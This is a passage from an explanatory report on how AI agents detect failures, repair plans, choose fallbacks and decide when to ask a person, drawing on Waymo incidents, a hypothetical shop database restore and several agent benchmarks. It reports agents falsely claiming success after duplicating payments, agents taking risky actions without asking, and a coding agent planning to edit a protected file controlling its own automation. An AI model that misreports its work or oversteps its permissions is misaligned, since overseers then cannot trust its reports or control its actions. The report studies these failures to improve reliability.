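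Incidents don't show how often failures happen, because nobody records how many similar situations ended well. Waymo's figures for the power cut don't give a failure rate either. Dividing 1,593 stops by 7,000 dark signals gives about 23%, but many of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals, and a car that waited three minutes and then crossed would count in both figures. Waymo also points out that an expert has to review each stop to decide whether the car needed help.

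The city's count of 42 incidents is incomplete because transit controllers heard about more blocked vehicles than they recorded. SFMTA explains that its records exist to help staff deliver services, and that during an emergency staff put that work ahead of record-keeping. The city also found it hard to separate the effects of the stalled driverless cars from those of the power cut. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and most of them had nothing to do with the cars.

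Numbers can also change as people repeat them. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority wrote that more than 1,500 Waymo taxis had stalled, although only 829 were in the area. It appears to have counted each stop as a separate taxi.

Companies hold much of the missing information. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that on 9 January 2026 Waymo refused to tell the Public Utilities Commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the totals three weeks later. At the March hearing it still would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote staff it had for each car. Without those two figures, outsiders can't tell whether Waymo now has enough people for the next citywide emergency.

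The figures that companies do publish are useful mainly as leads. Potter reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure is an average over all of Waymo's driving, and ordinary streets dominate it, so it could be accurate even if the cars handle closed freeway lanes badly.

The choice of incidents is also skewed towards failures that people see and report. Bystanders can film a taxi blocking an ambulance, but a company whose agent corrupts an internal spreadsheet may never notice, and has little reason to publicise the error if it does. Lemkin's loss became well known because he chose to post about it. Anthropic's account of its office shop is unusual because the company set out to report what its agent did well and badly. The four incidents here are therefore a poor guide to which kinds of failure are most common, and taxis are prominent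 among them because they operate in public.

Repeated incidents are somewhat more informative, because they test a repair. Three cars entered the closure near Burlingame after Waymo's summer update, so the update had not solved the problem, though it may still have helped. Waymo calls the episodes largely isolated, the Department of Motor Vehicles calls them recurring, and both descriptions could be accurate if the cars had passed thousands of other closures safely. To settle the matter, Waymo would have to publish how many closed lanes its cars encountered, and how many they entered, before and after the update.

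## How can an agent notice that its plan no longer fits, and repair it?

Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes without detecting the problem, so police officers and a company committee had to catch it. An agent without such help has to detect the problem, diagnose it and repair its plan itself. Engineers have techniques for all three steps, but each fails in some cases.

### Checks before, after and throughout

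Detection starts with listing what each step of the plan needs. A precondition must be true before a step, and a postcondition must be true after it. For the online shop's runbook, the list might look like this:

| Step | Check before | Check after |
|---|---|---|
| Stop writes | The alert is real | A test order fails |
| Find the latest backup | The agent can read the backup folder | The file is about as large as yesterday's |
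| Restore it to a separate copy | The spare disk has enough room | The copy holds as many orders as the payment company's records |
| Resume writes | The copy has passed its checks | A test order appears in the database |

The agent also needs invariants, which are conditions that must hold throughout the repair. The shop can use the two protections suggested earlier, that at least one intact backup exists and that no completed order disappears. Checking them can reveal a fault that nobody listed, as checking a nuclear plant's safety functions can.

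The result of a check can go out of date. The disk may have room when the restore begins and fill up an hour later, so the agent has to repeat some checks during long steps.

Some planning languages require the writer to state preconditions and effects. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) compared one of them, PDDL, with ordinary English on 104 tasks on live websites. GPT-5 nano's plans averaged 4.4 parts in PDDL and 5.5 in English, and 84.6% of the PDDL parts matched something in a human plan, compared with 70.6% of the English parts.

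After each part, GPT-5 nano also judged whether the actions had achieved the intended result. In one task, an agent had to find offers at a Six Flags amusement park but failed three times to select the park from a menu. GPT-5 nano correctly reported that the agent had never selected it. Aghzal and colleagues reviewed 50 such judgments and agreed with 41. At that rate, if errors are independent, all five checks in a five-part plan would be right about 37% of the time. An ordinary program is more reliable for checking anything it can measure, such as a file's size.

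### Why a second source is necessary

Even a careful agent can miss a fault if the wrong result looks normal. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* separately measures how often agents notice a fault and how often they recover from it. It covers six models from 2025 or earlier, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no deliberate fault, partly because the test environments produced some errors of their own.

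In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, an added instruction to check every result didn't improve detection in Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model that received it, with or without extended reasoning. The warning in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues helped most models. The type of fault may explain the difference. Common sense is enough to reject a share price of −$50, but the faults in the first study were subtler, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or an item dropped from a list. An agent can reread a result like that without finding anything wrong.

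More reasoning didn't solve the problem either. Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than similar models without extended reasoning. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but the two groups recovered about equally often.

The agent therefore needs information from a source that doesn't share the fault. The backup program's success message, log and email all come from the same program, so their agreement adds almost no evidence. A second AI model that reads them is relying on that program too. The payment company's records are more useful because the company records a payment whether or not the shop's backup disk is full. If those records list 122,000 paid orders and the restored database holds 61,000, the agent has good evidence that half the orders are missing.

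Counting rows wouldn't reveal the forty scrambled orders, because the total would still be right. Cancelled orders may also prevent an exact match, so the agent has to allow some difference. If it allows 1%, it won't notice if a backup lacks 0.5% of the orders.

### Finding the cause

Once the agent has detected a problem, it has to decide whether the fault is passing or lasting. It can often find out by waiting and trying again. Suppose 80% of the shop's timeouts are passing faults, and each retry during a passing fault has a 70% chance of success. A lasting fault defeats every retry. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the fault is lasting:

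| Failed retries | Chance that the fault is lasting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 3 | 90% |

After three failures, another retry has only about a 7% chance of success, so the agent should try something else. This estimate assumes that retries are independent, but ten quick attempts can all fall within the same short outage. Programmers therefore usually make a program wait longer after each failure.

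When a fault persists, the agent has to find which assumption failed. It can test possible explanations, starting with those that are quick and harmless to check. If the backup folder is empty, for example, the agent can check the folder's name, then search for recent backups elsewhere, before it considers a repair that changes anything.

Finding a fault from the record of a finished run is much harder. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentChaosBench, a set of 275 records from five multi-agent systems. In 250 of them, the researchers had introduced one of ten types of fault. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and four Qwen models with at most 14 billion parameters read the records and tried to name the fault. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best, but its first guess was right only 24.8% of the time, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It identified the faulty component in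 31% of cases, and both the component and the type of fault in 22%.

Performance depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault | Cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro's top three guesses included it |
|---|---|
| A tool returned an error | 24 of 25 |
| A request to another agent timed out | 23 of 25 |
| A tool responded about 15 seconds late | 11 of 25 |
| A tool returned corrupted data | 4 of 25 |
| An agent repeated the same call | 2 of 25 |
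| A safety check approved a request it should have blocked | 1 of 25 |

The result for repeated calls is surprising, because the records listed how many times each identical call had occurred. A few lines of ordinary code could probably detect these repeats, but Zhang and colleagues left rule-based detection for later work.

A record of a normal run on the same input helped with some faults, raising Qwen3-14B's success by 55 points for oversized responses and 35 points for slow tools. But it didn't help models recognise the faulty safety check, and it made them worse at recognising corrupted data. The shop could still save the record of a successful restore so its agent can check how long one normally takes.

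In the AGNI experiments, GPT-5.5 usually found the cause of a fault while it worked, so the AgentChaosBench scores don't show that agents usually fail to diagnose faults during a task. The two studies used different faults and models. An agent in the middle of a task can also test its guess by opening a file or repeating a search, while the models in AgentChaosBench had only the finished record.

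### Choosing a repair

An agent has five main repairs to choose from:

| Repair | Example at the shop | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Request the backup list again after a timeout | The fault is lasting, or the first request had worked |
| Use a substitute tool | Restore to a different server | The substitute has the same fault |
| Return to a checkpoint | Discard a half-finished restore and start from a saved copy | The saved copy already contains the fault |
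| Compensate | Refund a customer after a double charge | The customer has already paid an overdraft fee |
| Replan | Rebuild lost orders from payment records | The new plan relies on the same false assumption |

A checkpoint is a saved state that the agent can return to. Returning to it restores only what the agent saved, so it can undo changes to a database but can't unsend an email. To offset an action that a checkpoint can't undo, the agent needs to take a new step, called a compensating action.

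Aghzal and colleagues tested replanning by letting a model continue from the last successful part of its plan, or write a new plan, when part of the plan failed repeatedly. One round of replanning substantially improved GPT-5 nano's results, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gained little. Some of the improvement may have come just from having another attempt.

The new plans resembled human plans less closely, even though the agent completed more of their parts. With PDDL, the share of human steps missing from the plan rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. But models were instructed to leave out completed steps, so many of the missing steps may already have been done.

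A good plan was not enough for GPT-5 nano, which completed only 36.4% of the tasks even with plans based on human experts' work. When it could choose from the wider set of actions tested, about a third of the actions it took had no effect on the web page. All three models in the study were small, inexpensive ones from 2025, so current agents may carry out plans much better.

### When a retry does the job twice

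Retrying is the simplest repair, but it can cause serious harm if the first attempt worked. Suppose the agent asks the payment company to charge a customer $80 and the request times out. The request may have been lost, it may still be on its way, or the charge may have gone through and only the reply was lost.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on this problem in September 2026, using simulated services for payments, email, software releases and other work. The six strongest models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. The table gives the share of cases in which they performed an action more than once.

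| What had happened | Duplicated the action |
|---|---|
| The action worked, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| The action worked, but the server reported an error | 8% |
| The request was still on its way | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

The models did well when only the reply was lost because they checked for the charge before sending another request. The same check failed when the request was still on its way, because they found no charge and sent a second request before the first one arrived. GPT-6 Astra did best in this situation, producing duplicates in 25% of cases, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. Every task included an instruction to perform each action exactly once. Removing it made no difference to the strongest models, but weaker and faster ones produced markedly more duplicates.

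Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. The agent's first request may have disappeared, or it may be delayed until tomorrow, and the agent sees exactly the same things in both cases until the request arrives. To finish the job if the request has disappeared, the agent has to send it again at some point, say after an hour. It will then do the same if the request is only delayed, and the original will create a duplicate when it arrives.

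Waiting helps if the agent knows the longest possible delay. When late requests always took 90 seconds, software that waited 120 seconds before checking succeeded 99% of the time without duplicates. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour succeeded only 84% of the time, and tasks took about 50 minutes on average.

A better solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out a request with a given label only once and returns the original result if the label arrives again. When Li made keys available for every action that needed one, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 late requests that agents resent with the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining problems arose when an agent sent its first request without a key or changed the key for the retry. Software can prevent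 both mistakes by attaching the keys itself.

But the service must already support keys, because an agent can't add that support during an emergency. The shop should also find out whether its own software retries requests automatically. In Li's tests, hidden retries cut the share of tasks completed without duplicates from 72% to 50%.

The agent's final report is little help in finding these errors, because agents reported success in 90% of the cases where they had duplicated an action. To find them, the shop would have to compare its orders with the payment company's charges.

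### Two runs through the loop

A simple loop can combine these mechanisms:

```
plan = steps, each with checks before and after
repairs = 0

while plan has steps left:
    problem = failed check before the step, or broken invariant
    if no problem:
        save a checkpoint
        run the step
        problem = error, failed check after it, or broken invariant
    if no problem:
        mark the step as done and continue

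    repairs = repairs + 1
    cause = test the assumptions that could explain the problem
    if repairs > limit, or no safe repair is available:
        move to a fallback state, escalate and stop
    else if the fault is passing and the step is safe to repeat:
        wait, then retry
    else if a substitute tool can do the step:
        switch to it
    else:
        return to a checkpoint or compensate, if necessary
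        plan = new steps from the present state
```

Suppose first that the spare disk is too full for the restore. The agent confirms the alert, stops writes and finds the latest backup. Before the restore, it checks the disk and finds 150 GB free, but the database needs 400 GB. A minute later it checks again and gets the same result. It then lists the largest files and finds that old backups fill most of the disk.

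The invariant rules out deleting old backups to make room, because the agent hasn't yet tested the latest backup and an old one might be the only intact copy. The agent instead restores the database to a second server, and the number of orders matches the payment records. The shop's programs still connect to the old server, so the agent adds a step to redirect them before it resumes writes.

In the second run, the disk has room but the backup is truncated. Suppose nobody included the check on the backup's size. The log shows success, the restore finishes without an error, and every check passes until the agent counts the orders and finds 61,000 instead of 122,000.

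The restore may have stopped early, or the backup may be incomplete. The agent counts the orders in the backup file and finds 61,000 there too, so another restore would give the same result. It tries the previous night's backup, which matches the payment records for that date. But that backup lacks 900 completed orders, which breaks the other invariant, so the agent plans to rebuild those orders from payment records and confirmation emails. If some delivery addresses are missing, it has no safe repair left, so it keeps writes stopped and asks a person.

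Without the count, the same loop would have resumed writes with half the orders missing. The loop can catch only the problems that someone thought to check for.

### Catalogues of exceptions

Designers of business software worked on these problems long before AI agents existed. Russell, van der Aalst and ter Hofstede (2006), in *Workflow Exception Patterns*, studied workflow systems, which move work such as customer orders through a series of tasks. They identified five types of exception:

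- A task fails.
- A deadline passes.
- A necessary person or piece of data is unavailable.
- An outside event interrupts the work.
- The work violates a rule that must always hold.

For each exception, a designer decides what to do with the affected task, what to do with other work in progress, and whether to undo or compensate for any damage. Russell and colleagues list 15 options for the first decision and three for each of the others, making 135 combinations. In one example, a warehouse worker misses the deadline for collecting an order. The system gives the task to someone else and adds a small credit to the customer's account if the order can't leave within 48 hours.

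Commercial software lagged behind. Russell and colleagues examined eight workflow systems and process languages and found that missed deadlines were the only problem many of them could handle, and that none could handle unavailable people or data.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELDA*, apply a similar approach to AI agents. They reviewed 55 studies and identified 36 types of exception, from ambiguous goals to outdated memories and unavailable tools. Their system classifies an exception and looks up one of 48 responses. Each response combines three parts:

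| Part | Options |
|---|---|
| Local handling | 40 actions, such as retrying, switching tools or repairing the plan |
| Flow control | Continue, skip the step or abort |
| State recovery | Do nothing, return to an earlier state or compensate |

If the response fails, the system passes the problem to a person, another agent or a backup program.

Zhou and colleagues tested SHIELDA on a single failure that they provoked deliberately. They told AutoPR, a coding agent, to add a reviewer to a proposed software change and to mention the review in a file. The agent planned to edit a protected file that controls its own automation, and GitHub refused the change. Retrying could not help, so the researchers traced the error to the plan. A new prompt prohibited changes to protected files, and the agent wrote a different plan that GitHub accepted.

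This is weak evidence that SHIELDA works. Zhou and colleagues analysed the logs by hand to simulate part of the system, so the test doesn't show that software could have made the diagnosis. They also count the goal as met, although the new plan only created a text file asking for a review. It couldn't have added the reviewer, because the username was made up for testing.

A catalogue of exceptions can't be complete either. Russell and colleagues acknowledge that designers can write responses only for the types of exception they expect. They also assume that the system immediately detects each exception and its type, which would not be true of the truncated backup. SHIELDA's one test involved a missing permission, which none of the 36 types in its catalogue quite fits. Zhou and colleagues classified it as a "protocol mismatch", the closest match.

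General responses to symptoms, like those that nuclear plants adopted, solve part of this problem. The shop could have a rule that if restored data fails any check, the agent keeps writes stopped, preserves every copy and looks for another source. The agent can follow this rule without first identifying the fault, which helps because models did badly at that in AgentChaosBench.

The agent still has to detect the symptom, and another source has to exist. A general response can also cost more than a specific one, because the shop loses sales while writes are stopped. Specific responses therefore make sense for common faults, and general ones for the rest, including new kinds of incident.

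### How much of the plan to fix in advance

A fixed plan is easier to audit because a reviewer can read every step before the agent starts and later compare the plan with the log. But an agent that follows a fixed plan will continue until a check fails, even if an earlier result should have made it stop.

An agent that chooses each step after reading the last result can adapt sooner, including to surprises that no check covers, but nobody knows beforehand what it will do. Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff (2026), in *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning*, point out that when agents freely decide which other agents to call, people can't be sure the process will reach a required approval before something changes.

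One system for a factory with interchangeable modules combines conventional planning software with a language model. The planning software works out the steps and guarantees that they satisfy the stated constraints. If no plan is possible, it identifies a small set of constraints that conflict. The language model then explains the conflict and suggests a change to the software's description of the factory. Once a person approves the change, the software plans again.

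Vieira da Silva and colleagues tested the system on 23 cases. It answered nine of ten questions about the factory correctly and handled all four requests for which a plan was possible. It suggested a specific repair for three of four impossible requests. In all five cases that required adapting to a change, it reached a workable plan with a person's approval. The test was small and didn't compare the mixed design with the alternatives.

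The planning software's guarantee also holds only if its description of the world is accurate. If the description lists a truncated backup as complete, the software can produce a plan that is valid under that description but restores only part of the database.

The shop could require four steps: stop writes, restore to a separate copy, count the orders, and resume writes only if the count is right. The agent could choose which backup to use, where to restore it and how to investigate a problem. An auditor would then need to verify only a few steps, and the database software could refuse new orders until the count was right.

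This arrangement would also help with the forty scrambled orders. The restore goes to a separate copy, so the agent can take those forty rows from the 23-hour-old backup and leave the newer orders alone.

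## When should an agent stop or ask a person?

When an agent has no safe repair left, it can move to a fallback state that limits harm, ask a person to decide, or do both. Both options take time or money, so an agent that stops or asks at every doubt is not much use.

### What makes a fallback state safe

A system must be able to reach a good fallback state while the fault is still present, and stay there without making further decisions until help arrives. Staying there must do less harm than carrying on, and somebody must find out that the system has stopped. A goods lift that halts between floors and sounds an alarm meets all these conditions.

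An aircraft can't stop in flight. The crew have to keep it flying until it lands, so the best they can do is fly in a simpler way and divert to a nearby airport. Operators can shut down a nuclear reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel goes on producing heat and still needs cooling. Rabanser and colleagues note that both industries often use safe modes when uncertainty passes a set limit, but the reactor example shows that even a safe mode can depend on working equipment.

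The right fallback also depends on the situation. Stopping is usually safe for a car, but Waymo's cars blocked fire crews when they waited in the road, and Cruise's taxi dragged a pedestrian when it pulled over. The online shop has a similar choice when its database fails:

| Fallback | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop writes | Existing orders and backups | All new sales |
| Save new orders in a separate queue | Existing orders and most new sales | The shop may sell stock it doesn't have, and someone has to enter the orders later |
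| Close the whole website | Customer data, if an attacker may have broken in | All new sales, and customers can't track their orders |

Stopping writes protects the data but also stops sales. If the shop normally takes $3,000 an hour, a ten-minute stop loses about $500 in sales, and during a big promotion it might lose ten times that. A queue would then be better, unless the fault is an intrusion, in which case the queue would keep collecting customers' details for the attacker.

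An agent that stops halfway through overwriting the live database leaves it worse off than before, so the runbook should mark the points where stopping is safe. Restoring to a separate copy also helps, because the agent can abandon the copy at any time.

### The price of a question

Suppose the agent has chosen an action and there is a probability p that it is wrong. Acting has an expected cost of p times the cost of an error. Asking has a fixed cost, mainly the time of the person who answers. If that person always gives the right answer, the agent should ask when:

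p × cost of an error > cost of asking

If an error costs $5,000 and asking a person costs $50, the threshold for asking is a 1% chance of error (50 ÷ 5,000). The agent should ask unless it is more than 99% likely to be right.

The threshold for asking is higher when people are slow or make mistakes. If the shop must stop writes for ten minutes while it waits for an answer, asking costs $550 and the threshold is 11%. If answers are immediate but the person catches only 80% of errors, asking prevents less harm, so the threshold is $50 ÷ $4,000, or 1.25%.

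The agent also has to estimate p, and the rule can fail badly if the estimate is wrong. If an agent puts its chance of error at 0.5% when the true chance is 5%, it acts every time, because its estimate is below the threshold. Over 1,000 decisions it makes about 50 errors, which cost $250,000, while asking every time would have cost $50,000.

An estimate that is right on average is still not enough. Consider two agents that each make 1,000 decisions and would get 100 of them wrong:

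| | Estimated chance of error | Questions | Errors that remain | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10% for every decision | 1,000 | 0 | $50,000 |
| Agent B | 49% for 200 decisions, 0.25% for the other 800 | 200 | 2 | $20,000 |

Both agents are well calibrated, meaning that their estimates match how often they are wrong. But only Agent B can discriminate, meaning that it can tell its likely failures from its likely successes, so Agent A has to ask about everything.

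### Do agents know when they are likely to be wrong?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured both abilities in a study presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

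Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some tools fail. After an agent finished a task, they asked it to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100.

They turned the results into twelve measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The ranges below come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages each model's scores over the two benchmarks:

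| Area | Measure | Range across 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated attempts | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Same order of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Same use of time and money | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Success when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Success when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Success when the instructions are reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
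| Predictability | Calibration | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Telling failures from successes | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score, which combines the two above | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Keeping to set constraints | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Mildness of the violations that occur | 0.39–0.88 |

The robustness scores are ratios, so a score of 0.81 for tool failures means that the agent kept 81% of its normal success rate. Most models scored close to 1, which seems hard to reconcile with the large falls that Zhu and colleagues found when tools failed.

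The design of the faults probably explains most of the difference. About 90% were timeouts, server errors, usage limits or lost connections, which are all explicit faults. The test software also retried failed calls automatically, up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The software introduced a fault into 20% of calls, so only about 2% of calls returned a failure to the agent. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that an agent can cope with a truncated backup.

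Calibration has improved a great deal. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, so a score of 0.93 means an average gap of about 7 percentage points. Claude models did particularly well. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was even consistently underconfident, which would lead it to ask a person too often.

The results for telling failures from successes are worse, and this is the ability that makes asking affordable. To calculate the score, the researchers take every pair of one success and one failure and count how often the agent gave the success the higher confidence. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best model's average was 0.75. On τ-bench, recent models have generally improved:

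| On τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Success when tools fail | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Telling failures from successes | 0.57 | 0.72 |

These figures, from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, cover only 26 tasks, so small differences mean little. There was no clear improvement on GAIA. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate model got 79.2% of answers right but was the worst of the 15 models at telling its failures from its successes, scoring 0.57. A model that got only 25.7% right scored 0.76. One possible reason is that the errors a strong model still makes are the ones it rates as likely to be correct.

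Another limit of the study is that it measured confidence after the task, when the agent could look back at any errors it had met. An agent about to erase a database has to judge whether to ask a person before it acts, with less information.

Better models could make the problem less important. If an agent were wrong less than 1% of the time on every kind of decision, under the shop's threshold it would never need to ask. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan respond that high-stakes unsupervised work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. Recent forecasts of slow progress in AI have often been wrong, so this one may be too. But an average error rate below 1% would still not be enough if the errors were concentrated in unanticipated cases.

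How well an agent can tell which cases to hand to a person already affects what it costs to run. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence score, and a human reviewed answers that scored below a chosen level. Without help, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time, so they would look nearly equal on an ordinary leaderboard. To qualify for a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. At $50 a review, GPT-5.4's reviews would cost $4,800 more for every 1,000 cases.

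Chatrath and colleagues choose the confidence threshold using one set of cases and check it on another set they kept aside. They also calculate how accurate the reviewers must be for the arrangement to reach its target. These are sensible precautions, but both sets come from the same population, so the check doesn't show what happens when the population changes.

### A guarantee for familiar cases

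A statistical method called conformal prediction can give a guarantee even when a model's confidence is badly calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a system that lets a robot decide when to ask for help. In the paper's example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

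KnowNo works in four steps:

1. A language model writes several possible next actions, and the software adds "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability is above a cutoff.
4. If one option is left, the robot does it. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The software sets the cutoff using past situations for which people have supplied the right answer. Suppose there are 99, and the robot's owner wants the right option to survive step 3 at least 90% of the time. For each situation, the software calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option. It ranks the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest. If that is 0.80, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives 60% to the plastic bowl and 30% to the metal one, both survive and the robot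 asks. If it gives them 85% and 10%, only the plastic bowl survives, and the robot uses it.

The guarantee assumes that the new situation comes from the same source as the other 99. If it does, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, where the right option always survives. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If they are poor, the cutoff falls, more options survive and the robot asks more often.

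Ren and colleagues calibrated their system on 400 situations. They scored each multi-step plan by its weakest step, so that the guarantee covers the whole plan. Their robots needed 10% to 24% less help than robots using other methods.

The guarantee holds only if the person answers correctly and new situations come from the same distribution as the calibration set. An unanticipated case usually breaks the second condition. Suppose the software keeps the right option in 92% of familiar cases but only 10% of novel ones. If 2% of the calibration cases were novel, the overall rate is about 90%, as guaranteed. If novel cases then rise to 20%, the overall rate falls to about 76%, and the software does not flag the change.

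Even without a distribution shift, the guarantee holds only on average across all cases. A system with a 90% guarantee can still fail every time on a rare kind of case, as long as that kind makes up no more than 10% of the total.

*INSIGHT* (2025), a later paper that also studies when robots should ask for help, tests conformal methods as a comparison and notes the same condition. The methods' guarantee formally holds only when the training, calibration and test data come from the same distribution. The paper then creates a shift in distribution by moving the objects and adding unfamiliar ones.

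A shift can also come from other agents. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated a model while it answered questions alone. The target was for the model's set of possible answers to include the right answer 90% of the time. When the model also read the answers of other agents that all gave the same wrong answer, its set included the right answer only 74% of the time. The questions were the same, so a monitor that looked for unusual questions would have found none. This matters for any organisation whose agents check each other's work before deciding whether to call a person.

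*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) and *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) propose conformal methods that allow for some change in the cases. Such corrections generally need examples of the new cases or feedback on recent answers, which become available only after the first case of a new kind has arrived.

### Does asking help?

The threshold rule assumes that an agent can make good use of an answer. In *DRIFT-BENCH* (February 2026), Bao, Zhang and colleagues tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.2, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They took tasks that models could already do and introduced a flaw into each request. Agents attempted the flawed tasks with and without permission to ask questions. Another language model played the user and had access to the original request.

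Some tasks involved an operating system or a database, which the agent could inspect for itself. The results for those were encouraging:

| Flaw in the request | Average fall in success without questions | Average gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear goal | 44% | 8.9 points |
| False premise | 41% | 8.4 points |
| Missing or wrong detail | 50% | 19.8 points |
| Ambiguous wording | 46% | 14.8 points |

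The drops are relative to each model's success on the original requests. GPT-5.2's gains are uncertain because its scores without questions differ between two parts of the paper, but leaving out the model changes the averages by less than two points.

Asking helped most when the user had a fact the agent lacked, such as which date to filter orders by. It helped least when the request rested on a false premise, which is the flaw most like a broken assumption in a plan. A real user might help even less there, because someone who believes the false premise can't correct it when asked.

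Other tasks used outside services that the agent could reach only by sending requests. Agents did worse on these tasks when they were allowed to ask questions, by about 25 points for ambiguous wording. Bao and colleagues found two reasons. After switching to conversation, agents sometimes stopped writing their requests in the strict format the services needed. They also mistook technical errors for a problem with the user's request and gave up when they could have tried again. Both look like faults in how the models handled the option to ask, and newer models may not have them.

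Agents also often failed to ask before taking risky actions. When a request had a false premise or a missing detail and the task involved a high-risk tool, they avoided using the tool before asking only about 29% of the time. Success also varied with the simulated user, averaging about 57% with users who avoided giving details and more than 67% with users who were logical or who answered quickly.

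### When every agent asks at once

A threshold that works for one agent can fail when many agents use it. Suppose a hosting company runs 60 agents, each looking after a different shop's database and sending about one request an hour. The company's reviewers can answer 120 requests an hour, so they are busy half the time. If requests arrive at random, agents wait roughly a minute for an answer on average.

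Then a fault at a shared cloud provider affects every shop, and requests rise tenfold to 600 an hour. The reviewers can still answer only 120 an hour, so the backlog grows by 480 an hour. If the fault lasts one hour, a request that arrives at the end of it waits four hours. When requests return to normal, the reviewers can answer only 60 more an hour than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes another eight hours.

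Waiting for an answer can also cost more than the error it would prevent. If a shop loses $3,000 an hour while writes are stopped, a four-hour wait costs $12,000 to avoid a $5,000 error. Under a literal reading of the rule, the agent should then act even if it is certain to be wrong. In practice, the agent needs a cheaper fallback, such as the queue for new orders, or a faster way to get an answer.

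Hiring enough reviewers for the busiest hour would solve the problem, but it would be expensive. The company would need five times as many, and they would be busy only 10% of the time in normal hours. Three other remedies are cheaper, but each has a drawback.

Software can group requests that share a cause. If 540 of the 600 requests come from the cloud fault, one decision could cover all of them, leaving the reviewer with 61 decisions an hour. But a wrong decision would damage many shops at once, and some of the 540 may have a different problem that looks the same. A reviewer can reduce both risks by applying the decision to ten shops and checking the results before applying it to the rest.

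The company can also set a default for when nobody answers within, say, 15 minutes. If agents go ahead by default, a large fault removes human review when they are most likely to be wrong, but if they wait, the same fault stops every shop. It makes more sense to base the default on whether the agent can undo the action. An agent could restore a backup to a separate copy without an answer, but would wait for one before erasing any orders.

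The simplest remedy is to limit the number of agents per reviewer. The limit should be based on the bad hours, when each agent sends ten requests. In those hours the reviewers could support only 12 agents, although average figures suggest 120. Grouping requests would allow many more, so the company has to estimate how many requests from a shared fault would have the same answer.

The speed of review also affects its quality. If two reviewers share 120 requests an hour, each has one minute per request, which may be enough to approve a plausible plan but not to find its flaws.

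### Agents on call

Engineers who run online services take turns being on call to respond to alerts at any hour. In August 2026, two software engineers made opposite predictions about what will happen when agents take over that job.

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should respond first. Companies set their alerts to go off rarely to avoid waking engineers, so they ignore small signs of trouble, such as an error rate that is normal but different from last week's. Agents could investigate thousands of these signs, fix what they can, and page a person only for novel problems, with the evidence already collected. Tane is building a product, polylane, to do this work, and discloses that commercial interest.

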